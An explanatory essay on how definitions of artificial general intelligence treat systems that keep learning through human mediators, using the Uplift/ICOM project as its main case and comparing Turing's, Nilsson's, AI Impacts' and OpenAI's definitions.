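# Whether a system that keeps learning through people can be called AGI, and how definitions of AGI conflict

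## What AGI and human mediation mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose intelligence covers a wide range of problems, usually at human level or above. Researchers disagree about exactly what qualifies as AGI, and the disagreement matters most for systems that do not work alone.

Suppose a system answers questions well on medicine, contract law and many other subjects. A group of people read its draft answers, correct mistakes and add missing facts, and the system keeps what they add. Without them it can still answer questions, but it stops improving. Whether the system is itself a general intelligence, or only a program supported by people who are, depends on what AGI means and on whether those people count as part of the system. Uplift, which ran from 2019 to 2022, learned through people in a similar way, and its builders presented it as a kind of AGI, though not an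 independent one.

### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, was worried about arms races between countries with self-replicating factories and very capable computers. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, that can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace human intelligence almost anywhere in industry or the military. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace one in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle. He saw danger in production and fighting that no longer depended on people, who get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse.

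AI researchers did not notice the paper, and a second group came up with the same phrase a few years later. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not very fond of it but found nothing better. He heard about Gubrud only some years later.

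Recollections differ slightly on who coined the term. Peter Voss, another researcher who wanted to return to the old aim of building thinking machines, told Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg decided on it together. These accounts are compatible if one person proposed the name and several agreed to it. The book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, came out at the end of 2006 (Goertzel remembers it as 2005).

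The term AGI was meant to distinguish general systems from narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small family of tasks. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, gave chess programs and medical diagnosis as examples of narrow AI. In their account, an AGI would solve many sorts of complex problem in many domains and would also control itself. They did not think that solving narrow problems one by one would produce general intelligence. In the *Introduction* to a later book on AGI theory, Wang and Goertzel reported that most AGI researchers likewise believed that bundling special-purpose systems together would not produce a general one. They already treated the precise definition of AGI as one of the field's research questions.

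Not everyone liked the contrast. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to people who thought their field had shrunk to projects like Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as an insult to everyone else in the field. She points out that some of the supposedly limited work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. Goertzel had a similar concern about the rival name "strong AI", because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to him needlessly rude about existing systems. "Strong AI" also already had another meaning in philosophy, concerning whether a computer can really have a mind.

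A pocket calculator does arithmetic far better than any person but can do nothing else, while the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) could write about almost anything, but badly. Musser uses this comparison in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* to show that generality and skill are separate dimensions, which people now tend to merge. Partly for that reason, AI met some older definitions of AGI years ago and still falls short of others, and the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 restarted the argument. Goertzel concedes that "general" was never quite the right word, since every real intelligence is better at some problems than at others.

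### How people shape a system

Human mediation means people shaping what a system learns or answers by adding, correcting, ranking or filtering its material. Nearly every AI system has had some, but systems differ in when it happens.

Much human mediation happens before release. In its simplest form, workers label thousands of photographs "cat" or "dog", and a training program adjusts the system until its guesses match their labels. Makers of chatbots also train them on human ratings, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The chatbot then answers many requests, and training pushes it towards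 the answers that score well. A limited number of human judgements can therefore influence answers to requests that no rater saw.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, places learning from human comparisons at the end of a training sequence. The model is first pre-trained on a large body of text, sometimes with a second round of pre-training, and then fine-tuned on example answers. The last stage is RLHF or a related method that learns from the comparisons directly. After training, the chatbot can answer the same way without the raters.

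People can also add knowledge while the system is in use, and the system keeps it. If a shop's help-desk program gives a customer the wrong deadline for returns, an employee can type in the right one, and every later customer gets the correction. Cyc, a project Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s, relied on people adding knowledge on a much larger scale. It was an attempt to write down all of common sense in formal logic, typed in by what Pennachin and Goertzel describe as a large staff of trained "knowledge encoders". Pennachin and Goertzel thought the result might be useful to an AGI one day but that it barely touched the kind of changing knowledge a mind needs. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) concerns a related modern approach, in which a small language model learns from its users' feedback on the job.

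Finally, people can intervene in a single answer by editing it or choosing among several versions. For example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for three drafts of a letter, picks the best, deletes a paragraph and sends it. The lawyer's work accounts for some of the letter's quality, but it doesn't change the chatbot.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese column on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 an AGI, describes a borderline case, an OpenAI demonstration in which two models had to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking a question. The newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. The user's reply shaped the result, but this looks more like a client briefing a contractor than an editor repairing the work.

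Of these forms, only mediation during service is continual. It goes on while the system is in use, and the system's learning stops or weakens when the people leave. Rating answers before release does not qualify, because it ends before anyone uses the product. Editing single answers can go on for years, but it teaches the system only when someone stores the corrections.

A company can collect its customers' ratings this month and train next month's model on them. The current model doesn't learn from those ratings, but the series of models keeps learning from people. Whether this counts as continual mediation depends on whether "the system" means one model or the whole series.

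### Learning after release

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep and build on new knowledge after release, without being retrained from scratch. It is difficult for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, because training them on new material can erase what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose it has learned task A and now trains only on task B. In its basic form, each training step changes the weights like this:

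θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L_B(θ(old))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_B for its error on task B. The gradient ∇L_B points in the direction in which that error rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way, and η controls how far. The rule doesn't include task A, so a step can overwrite weights that task A relied on, and the error on A may rise sharply while the error on B falls.

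Sources disagree about how serious forgetting is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the lost knowledge is gone for good unless someone retrains the network. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about the company the two have founded. *CLaaS* (2026), which presents a system for updating models from feedback they receive in use, cites evidence that larger language models forget more. The system counters forgetting with rehearsal, which means it stores earlier experience and mixes it into later training. This in effect puts task A back into the rule.

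A designer can also leave the weights unchanged and write new facts into a database that the system consults, as in the help-desk example. This avoids overwriting the network, though it is debatable whether looking up a note counts as learning.

Continual learning can happen without people. *CLaaS* uses feedback from the environment a model works in, and Sutton and Khurram Javed want agents that learn constantly from their own experience "rather than from us". Continual human mediation is the special case in which people supply the new knowledge or judge what to keep.

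On the other hand, the researchers who popularised AGI never expected it to learn without teachers. Pennachin and Goertzel thought intelligence needed "autonomous and incremental learning", and straight afterwards they listed the parties a system might learn from, including "teachers and trainers, human or not". The two are compatible, since children learn this way. But the same chapter describes Soar, an older project that aimed at a unified theory of the mind, as a problem-solving tool without real autonomy, which enthusiasts in American universities keep improving. The difference seems to be that a pupil turns a lesson into a skill, whereas Soar's enthusiasts improved the program themselves. A system with human mediators could fall almost anywhere between the two, depending on how it handles a correction.

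### Autonomy and the system boundary

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development on models. "Leads" here means that Claude can do most of a task from start to finish on a high-level instruction while people supervise, so its autonomy is considerable but incomplete.

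Whether a system acts autonomously is separate from whether it learns independently. One system might need a person's approval for every action and still learn entirely from its own experience. Another might run unattended using knowledge that staff supplied beforehand. The second is a standalone system while it runs, meaning that no person contributes to the work, even though it would know much less without its staff.

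The system boundary separates what is being judged from the help, tools and people around it. A school that allows calculators in an exam, for example, is testing the pupil plus the calculator. With AI, the choice of boundary can change the result a great deal. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

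Whether human mediators count as part of the system depends on where its boundary is drawn. If the boundary includes only the software, the mediators are outside help, like a friend whispering answers in an exam. If it also includes the mediators, the candidate for AGI is a group that already has generally intelligent members.

### Thresholds and grades

A system either meets or fails a threshold definition, while a graded definition gives it a score or level. The same idea can often support both. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a timeline of proposed definitions, quotes the "employment test" that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. To pass this threshold, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson also suggested a graded measure of progress, the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

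François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, wrote in 2019 that general intelligence is a spectrum, not something a system either has or lacks. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". Scientific American notes that their proposal still separates general systems from narrow ones but does not specify how many tasks a system must handle to count as general.

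Whether AGI is defined by a threshold or by degree affects how much a system's classification depends on its human mediators. Under a threshold definition, a system that passes with its mediators and fails without them can't be classified until someone decides whether their help counts. Under a graded definition, a tester can report one score with the mediators present and another after they leave, and treat the difference as a rough measure of their contribution. The tester would have to wait a while before taking the second score, because the mediators' stored corrections would keep helping the system after they left.

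## Uplift, a system taught by human mediators and presented as AGI

AGI Laboratory, a group of researchers and engineers that formed in 2016, ran Uplift from mid-2019 to January 2022. The builders called it a mediated artificial superintelligence (mASI), meaning that software and human mediators think as a group. A mediator is a person who adds to or corrects the system's candidate thoughts before it acts on them. Most of the published material on Uplift comes from its builders, mainly David J. Kelley and Kyrtin Atreides, and some of their claims are very large. With nearly all of them, it is hard to tell how much of the performance came from the software and how much from the people.

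### How Uplift handled a message

Suppose someone emails Uplift to ask whether a town should close its centre to cars. On the builders' account, the message would go through roughly these steps:

1. The message arrives. A topic, such as a news story, could start the process too.
2. Software turns the message into a knowledge graph, a network whose points ("nodes") stand for things like "town centre" or "traffic" and whose links stand for the relations between them. This software included language models, among them GPT-3 after its release in 2020.
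3. The graph enters a mediation queue and waits for people to look at it.
4. Mediators add ideas. One might point out that some disabled residents can't get around without a car. They also attach emotional values, which record how strongly an idea should evoke fear, trust and so on.
5. The system chooses among the candidates by how it "feels" about them. This is the builders' word for a calculation on the emotional values.
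6. The system stores the result in a graph database, which is its memory.

The last step makes the mediation continual. If another town asks a similar question a month later, the point about disabled residents is already in memory.

Mediators had a lot of influence because they supplied some of the candidates and affected how the candidates scored, but the system could still choose something else. Uplift therefore seems more like a student with teachers than like Soar, the older project whose enthusiasts kept improving the program themselves. It is harder to say whether Uplift learned much, because a system that only stored its teachers' remarks and retrieved them later would go through the same six steps as one that understood them.

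### The software behind it

Uplift ran on the seventh generation of the Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM), a cognitive architecture, or design for how a mind's memory, attention and motivation fit together. ICOM is unusual in using emotion to decide what matters. Atreides (2023) writes in *The Complex Chaos of Cognitive Biases and Emotional Observers* that every node in the graph, and every "surface" where a node connects to something else, carries emotional values. Many nodes had ten or more surfaces, and a few had over 1,500. A simple emotional vocabulary, such as the psychologist Robert Plutchik's, has eight basic emotions. With one value per emotion, a node with ten surfaces would carry 88 values, eight for itself and eight for each surface.

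A rise in one emotion can also strengthen or weaken another. The resulting emotional state affects which thoughts get attention in the "global workspace", a limited working memory where thoughts compete. In Uplift, this workspace held up to 64 gigabytes at a time. A single cycle of thought might include unrelated emails, news and simulations, which could still affect one another through the system's emotional state. Atreides recognises that this is a form of bias, but he thinks a human-like system needs some, because people use emotion and bias to cope with more information than they could reason through.

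Uplift started with a "seed" of less than one gigabyte of material, nearly all of it text, with emotional values already assigned. It was supposed to use these examples to generate values for new material. Atreides reports that the database grew to over 1.6 terabytes in fewer than 1,000 cycles. This growth is not a reliable measure of learning, because a database that stores emotional values on every node and surface can take up far more space than the text it came from.

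If its cycles were spread over the whole project, Uplift completed about one a day. That pace would suit a system whose thoughts wait in a queue for people, but it may also reflect the budget, since the builders spent less than $200 a month on cloud computing.

At the end of the process, the system also used a language model to turn material it had selected from its graph into an email reply. It made several attempts, graded each on how well it kept the intended meaning, and revised the material if none was good enough. For this reason Atreides describes the language models as translators rather than generators.

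I would be easy to overstate this distinction.

A language model that turns a handful of nodes into a page of advice has to supply much of the wording and probably some of the content. The quality of a fluent reply from Uplift could therefore come from ICOM, the mediators or the language model, and readers can't tell which from the reply alone.

### Mediation compared with human ratings

Atreides accepts that having people assign emotional values may sound "vaguely similar" to RLHF, the training of chatbots on human ratings, but he considers RLHF "a weak and shallow imitation". A rater who compares two answers expresses a single preference, while Uplift's seed came with a complete set of emotional values. Uplift also treated those values as starting points it could revise, not as the truth.

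He is right that a full set of values contains more information than a choice between two answers, but that information isn't necessarily better. Two people may agree that one answer is better than another and still disagree about how much fear or trust an idea deserves. Both methods also extend a limited number of human judgements to new cases, and only a direct comparison could show which does so more reliably.

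His comparison concerns the seed, which people prepared before the system started. Unlike RLHF raters, Uplift's mediators kept working after that for as long as the project ran, and this difference matters more to the question of AGI.

### The 2019 study

Kelley tested an early mediated system and published the results in the proceedings of a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures in Seattle in August 2019. The conference's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *10th BICA 2019*, lists his eight-page paper and a separate one by Kelley, M. Amon Twyman and S. Mason Dambrot on the experimental framework and definitions. Since Uplift only began running in mid-2019, the study can't have measured what Uplift learned over the following two and a half years.

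In the study, more than 30 people took a matrix reasoning test individually, a team made up mainly of teenage boys took it together, and the mediated system took it with its mediators. Each item in this kind of test typically shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker must work out which shape completes the pattern. The top score was 23. According to Kelley, the mediated system scored too high to be measured.

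A top score on a test can't distinguish a superintelligence from a group of people who are good at puzzles, because the test was too easy to find the test-taker's limit.

And the mediators may well have been able to solve the puzzles, which are designed for people. Suppose there were five of them, each able to solve 70% of the items, and that they missed different items at random. The chance that all five miss a particular item is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the group always recognises a correct answer when one member has it, the chance of a perfect score is

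(1 − 0.3⁵)²³ ≈ 0.95

One such person working alone would get a perfect score only about once in 3,650 attempts. These numbers are invented and rather generous, since everyone tends to get hard items wrong, but they show how a group of fairly ordinary people could get a perfect score without help from software.

The human team could also pool its answers, so beating the team is better evidence than beating individuals. But a team of mostly teenage boys is a poor match for the mediators unless the mediators were similar people. Promotional text for the project, reproduced in Mind Matters' *Can Uplift, a “Hive Mind” Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?* (2021), says that average people using an mASI-like system outperformed "highly intelligent humans who trained together as a team". The text cites Kelley. If that citation refers to the 2019 study, the team was the one made up mainly of teenage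 boys. They may have been very intelligent, but most readers probably wouldn't picture teenagers from that description.

The three groups did not include the two most important comparisons, which are the software alone and the same mediators without the software. If the mediators scored just as well by themselves, the software added nothing that the test could detect. A high score by the software alone would have given the builders much stronger evidence for machine intelligence. The number of mediators also matters, because each extra person gives the group another chance at every item. So does the number of runs, because one good result could be luck.

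*E-governance Experimental Framework Using a Mediated Artificial Superintelligence (mASI) System Research Study* (2021) proposed giving a fixed set of questions to groups using different methods and comparing the quality of their answers. If the same people worked both with and without the system, a design like this could separate the system's contribution from theirs. However, the study was planned as research on government, not as a retest of the 2019 result.

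The 2019 study also found that, of ten people who knew the system was a machine, six struggled to believe it. This resembles the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation, except that these people already knew the answer. The sample is so small that, even if it was random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. More importantly, if human mediators contributed ideas to the replies, the people who sensed a human mind behind them were partly correct.

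Finally, the study assessed the system on a consciousness scale that goes up to 133. Even a very high score would be weak evidence that the system is AGI, because Gubrud had said that his advanced AGI need not be conscious, and a conscious system could still be bad at most tasks.

### What the builders claimed and what they conceded

In a 2019 open letter, the builders announced the "world's first functional 'type' of AGI system". In a paper from the same year, however, Kelley conceded that the system was not an independent AGI and that it stopped thinking when the humans left.

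The two statements are compatible if "type" distinguishes two kinds of AGI, mediated and independent, and the builders had made only the mediated kind. But a reader of the letter who didn't know about the mediators would expect a machine that thinks by itself, which the builders admitted they did not have.

They also saw the dependence as an advantage, partly for safety. A system that can't think without people can't easily do something those people oppose, because they can correct a bad idea in the queue or leave. This is a safeguard if the mediators recognise the bad idea, but a weaker one if they are tired or careless, or if they share the system's mistake.

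Their other reason was that one person's biases can distort a decision, while several people with different views may notice each other's blind spots. Atreides extends this to cultures and philosophies, which a collective system could weight by their numbers. Groups with shares of 50%, 40% and 10% would have that much influence on the outcome, instead of the largest group deciding everything. He also says that, to the best of his knowledge, collective systems are the only known way to solve the hardest version of the problem of aligning AI with human values.

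That is much more than Uplift could demonstrate, and Atreides gives reasons for caution. He cites research in which a single highly narcissistic member spoiled a group's performance, and notes that groupthink can leave a group less intelligent than the individual whose idea it adopted. Mediation therefore corrects bias only when the mediators are varied and willing to disagree. A small circle of enthusiasts could instead teach the system their own biases and then approve the results.

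The argument from safety also weakens the claim to AGI, because the more the system needs its mediators, the safer it is and the less of the intelligence belongs to the software. By 2023 Atreides was emphasising independence instead, writing that ICOM-based systems "continue to dynamically grow, learn, and 'think' independent of human interaction", with examples drawn from Uplift. This is hard to reconcile with Kelley's concession. The system may have become more independent after 2019, or Atreides may have meant that it could work between conversations while still relying on mediation, in which case the concession would still stand.

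The builders' efficiency figures have a similar problem. Atreides contrasts Uplift's small seed and cheap computing with language models that need tens of terabytes of text and large clusters of processors, and he puts the advantage of ICOM-based systems at 10,000-fold. But Uplift used language models, so part of its ability depended on their training data. It also used its mediators' time and knowledge, which a cloud computing bill doesn't include.

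### "Made out of people"

Eric Holloway made the most direct objection when Mind Matters asked him about the project in May 2021. He called Uplift a variant of "Soylent AI" because, in his view, it is "made out of people". The name refers to *Soylent Green*, a 1973 film in which a popular food turns out to be made from human bodies.

Holloway was not surprised that Uplift gave more coherent answers than fully automated systems. A person who reviews the prompts can steer the software to the right part of its knowledge graph, and may also adjust the reply. He thought the builders didn't see this as a problem because people who believe that humans are algorithms have no clear place to draw the line between the human and the AI, so they can count the "human algorithms" as part of the machine.

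Holloway's scepticism was to be expected, since Mind Matters belongs to a centre that promotes human exceptionalism, and he was commenting on the project's public descriptions, which he found hard to decipher. But his main point still holds, because mediation is a simple explanation of Uplift's coherence and the 2019 study didn't rule it out. Uplift's builders also treated the flow of context from mediators as a key factor in the system's overall performance.

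His second point is weaker, because someone can count the mediators as part of the system without believing that people are algorithms, just as a company's output includes its employees' work. That doesn't settle whether it is sensible to judge a claim to AGI this way.

The builders' best reply to Holloway is an exchange from 12 February 2021, three months before he commented. Uplift had a "Bypass" function that let members of the research team question the system without going through the mediators. Atreides used it to ask whether Uplift would choose human extinction or kill millions of people to prevent it. The system returned two short labels from its graph, "no Kobayashi maru" and "save the millions". The Kobayashi Maru is a *Star Trek* training exercise designed to be unwinnable, which Captain Kirk beats by finding an option the exercise didn't offer. Atreides concludes that Uplift had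 recognised the question as a trap and rejected both choices. He compares this favourably with GPT-4, which declined to answer.

This is some evidence that the software could give a relevant answer without live help. The reference fits the question well, and Atreides says that *Star Trek* had not come up before and that the answer surprised the team. Skipping the queue for this question removed the mediators' immediate help, but the system had by then been running for about a year and a half, so its memory already held a great deal of mediated material.

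The answer is also short enough to be read in several ways. "Save the millions" could mean finding a third option, as Atreides thinks, or it could mean refusing to kill the millions, which leads to extinction in the question as posed. Atreides describes in detail how the system simulated the dilemma, was dissatisfied with both options and looked for another. But he also says the team lacked the engineering resources to fully log such intermediate steps in its earlier systems. Much of his account seems to be his reconstruction from the design and the six words.

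The Bypass also switched off the language model that usually translated the graph's output, so the reply came out as bare labels. It therefore gives a rare look at what the graph produced without either helper. The graph apparently did produce something, but it fell far short of the essays and policy advice the builders wanted credit for.

### The end of the project and its successor

The project ended in January 2022 with a final test. The team told Uplift that it would be advising a small country on policy and let it research the country, the region and the relevant subjects from scratch. Atreides says Uplift did this without the team's intervention, under close monitoring. It wrote a 13-page report on about half a dozen policy areas. The report cited sources, set out steps and strategy, recommended partnerships, pointed out competing interests and suggested further data to collect.

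Of all the builders' evidence, this report comes closest to showing useful work on a broad problem. If the software produced it alone, that would count against Kelley's earlier concession. But Atreides' statement about independence covers only the research, so it is unclear how much mediators or language models contributed to the writing. An outside assessment would need a record of each contribution and, ideally, experts to compare the report with human ones without knowing which was which. Atreides went much further, writing that in November 2023 Uplift was still the most advanced AI system "by a very wide margin", measured from this milestone, which his own team had chosen.

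AGI Laboratory then began rebuilding the system under the name Norn. Unlike Uplift, the new version was meant to work in real time and scale as needed. Atreides says the team deliberately built Uplift on a framework that couldn't scale. The eighth generation of ICOM was also meant to communicate with anything that uses the internet's basic protocol and to extend its own abilities while running. These plans weaken the safety case for mediation, because people who review thoughts in a queue would struggle to keep up with a fast system that can change itself.

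An announcement in Lifeboat Foundation's *Moving towards Artificial General Intelligence?* described Norn as a hybrid of "AGI-based technology" and collective intelligence. AGI Laboratory believed it was the first software with independent motivation based on human-like emotions. The announcement put the savings in data and energy at 90% each, a tenfold improvement. This is far below the 10,000-fold improvement that Atreides claimed for ICOM-based systems, though the two figures may use different comparisons. Norn was then in early alpha development. The company aimed to have a commercial product before the end of 2023, and representatives of two national governments were reportedly in initial talks about trying it. Atreides has continued to promote the design. In The Entropy Podcast's *Reimagining Intelligence The Future of AGI with Kyrtin Atreides*, he presents ICOM as radically different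 from mainstream AI built on large language models.

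## Definitions that count performance at tasks and jobs

Many definitions of AGI depend only on what a system gets done. Under these definitions, a program is an AGI if it can do the work of lawyers, translators and most other people as well as they do, regardless of how it works internally.

The best argument for defining AGI by performance is that people can check it. A lawyer can judge a contract drafted by a program without any theory of the mind, but researchers have no agreed way to find out whether the program is conscious. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", therefore want definitions to focus on "capabilities, not processes". They point out that language models perform well without learning as people do, which suggests that an AGI need not resemble a brain. Many of AGI's consequences also depend on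 performance. For example, a translator can lose her clients to a program whether or not it really understands French.

Mediated systems are hard to classify by performance, because a report written by software alone can look exactly like one written by software with help from five people. Anyone who defines AGI by performance has to decide whether to allow such help, and a single word in the definition often determines the answer.

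### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a practical test, the "imitation game." In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with an unseen partner.

Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks. But they don't think his test can define AGI, because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool, and language models already pass some versions of it. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, describes critics who found the test too concerned with behaviour and language and too detached from the physical world. He notes that, paradoxically, some of these critics call for even more demanding tests.

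The Turing test is not a useful test of a mediated system while its mediators are contributing. In the extreme case, a person types every reply and the system passes with no intelligence of its own.

*Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) lists Turing's own "child programme" among the attempts to make simple programs more capable by educating them. So Uplift could have taken Turing's test using everything its mediators had taught it beforehand, provided they didn't help during the test. The closest thing on record to such a test is the Bypass exchange, where Uplift returned two short labels from its graph, which few judges would mistake for a person's conversation.

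### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, based his 2005 employment test on the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his proposal at length. He took a sample of 22 jobs from the more than 1,500 listed in the America's Job Bank database, including dishwasher, paralegal, geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

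Nilsson expected people to teach a successful system its work. He argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could be taught to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of a separate program for each job (quoted in Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*).

Adams and colleagues distinguish teaching a system from rebuilding it. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but adapting its technology to insurance would have required substantial reprogramming, and people would also have had to score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare such reprogramming to performing brain surgery on someone every time a new sort of task comes up. In their view, an AGI may change its own structure dramatically over time, but its programmers should not make those changes for it.

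Uplift seems to have received both teaching and scoring from people. Mediators taught it when they pointed out a missing fact, and they also attached emotional values to ideas, which is a kind of scoring. If Uplift needed another round of scoring for every new subject, it was closer to Watson than to a trainee.

Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* asks whether human involvement has to be 0% for a system to count as AGI, and argues that people will want humans in the loop even after AGI arrives by every definition. A sensible rule would be to allow the system whatever help a human in the same job normally gets. Employers accept that a paralegal is doing the job when a lawyer checks the work, but most would disagree if five colleagues supplied the paralegal's arguments every day.

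Under this rule, a mediated system can pass if its mediators do no more than trainers and supervisors do. Uplift would still fail unless its mediators washed dishes for it, because the list includes that task and Uplift had no body. It would do better on Nilsson's graded measure, the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. The job its builders could best claim it could do is policy adviser, based on the 13-page report from the final test, but it is unclear how much of that report the software wrote.

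### High-level machine intelligence and the word "unaided"

Researchers who ask experts when AI will reach human level have to define that level. Many have used the term "high-level machine intelligence", though not always with the same meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as AI that could do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), a later survey, also used a typical human as the standard.

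AI Impacts, a research group that runs large surveys of AI researchers, uses a definition that is much harder to meet. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used this definition in a survey of 352 researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, used it again in an October 2023 survey of 2,778. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them.

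This definition changes Bostrom's "most" to "every" and requires machines to beat human workers on both quality and cost, rather than match a typical person. It also adds the word "unaided" without specifying what kind of aid it rules out. The natural reading is that nobody helps while the machine does the task. The word can hardly rule out all earlier help, because language models learn from text that people wrote. On the natural reading, a help-desk program that relies on a correction from last month is unaided today, but a system whose thoughts wait in a queue for mediators is not.

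Uplift therefore fails as it normally ran, with human mediators. It would also have failed without them, because the system stopped thinking when the humans left, as Kelley conceded in 2019.

The word "every" would be almost as big a problem for Uplift, because correcting drafts and adding missing facts are themselves tasks that people do. A machine that did every task better than people would also be better at mediating, so it wouldn't need human mediators. Bostrom's "most" could include a system that is good at nearly everything else but still needs people for this.

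Then there is the cost. Suppose a worker paid w per hour needs T hours for a task. A mediated system does the same task with m mediators, who each spend t hours on it at the same wage, and its software costs c. The system is cheaper only if

c + m·t·w < T·w

If five mediators each spend 15 minutes on a task, they use 75 minutes of labor in total. If a worker could do the task alone in an hour, the mediated system would cost more even if the software were free. The builders' figure of under $200 a month for cloud computing covers only c. Mediation can still be worthwhile on long tasks, where a few minutes of correction might save days of work.

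Small changes of wording also affect the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Other respondents forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. This is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, though they suspect the framing of the questions played a part.

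*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), offers a simpler explanation for the gap, that full automation also requires economic deployment. This seems to be a mistake, because respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A better candidate comes from jasmi.news, which remarks that most jobs are more than bundles of tasks, since they also take initiative, relationships and adapting to change. If respondents thought of jobs this way, the gap is relevant to mediated systems, which could do well on a list of separate tasks while people handled everything in between.

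### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, cited this definition in reporting the company's announcement that its new model probably marked the start of AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published this year put less weight on AGI than the charter did. The company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by a profit threshold instead.

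The charter's condition is easier to meet than the AI Impacts one because it uses "most" instead of "every" and doesn't mention cost. For a mediated system, the important phrase is "highly autonomous". However good Uplift's answers were, it does not qualify, because its thoughts normally went through a queue for people to work on.

But "highly autonomous" describes how a system works, and the charter sets no condition on how it learns. An accounting system could run unattended all day and have staff review its mistakes each evening and add corrections to its memory. Without those corrections, it would gradually fall behind changes in tax law. The system would rely on continual human mediation but still be highly autonomous during the working day. If it also outperformed people across most of the economy, it would meet the charter's definition. The same system would not meet it if staff had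 to approve each tax return before it went out. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends largely on whether people have to work on its answers or only update its memory.

The word "highly" is vague for systems between these cases. Interconnects asks whether a language model becomes autonomous once someone runs it in a simple loop, so that it keeps working without new instructions, and calls that "a stupid answer". It sounds odd that a few lines of code could turn a model into an AGI, but less so if the definition applies to the whole system, including its harness, since the same model can do much more with a good harness. Applying the definition to the whole system still leaves open how often a highly autonomous system may ask for help.

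Sarma and colleagues drop the phrase. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work, in many different fields, at least as well as people do, and they emphasise measurable performance over the autonomous pursuit of goals. They describe this definition as similar to the charter's. For most systems it is, but the difference could change whether a mediated system counts as AGI, because nothing in their wording excludes a system that does excellent work with people's help. Read very literally, their wording would also include a large consulting firm, so they presumably assume that the machine does most of the work.

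Morris and colleagues like the charter's focus on performance but have doubts about "economically valuable". Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. Markets may account for them indirectly through sales of books and films, though perhaps not in full. The phrase may also imply that a system must be in use to count, because a system that the law keeps off the market earns nothing. Morris and colleagues would count a system's ability to do the work, whether or not its use is allowed.

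### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

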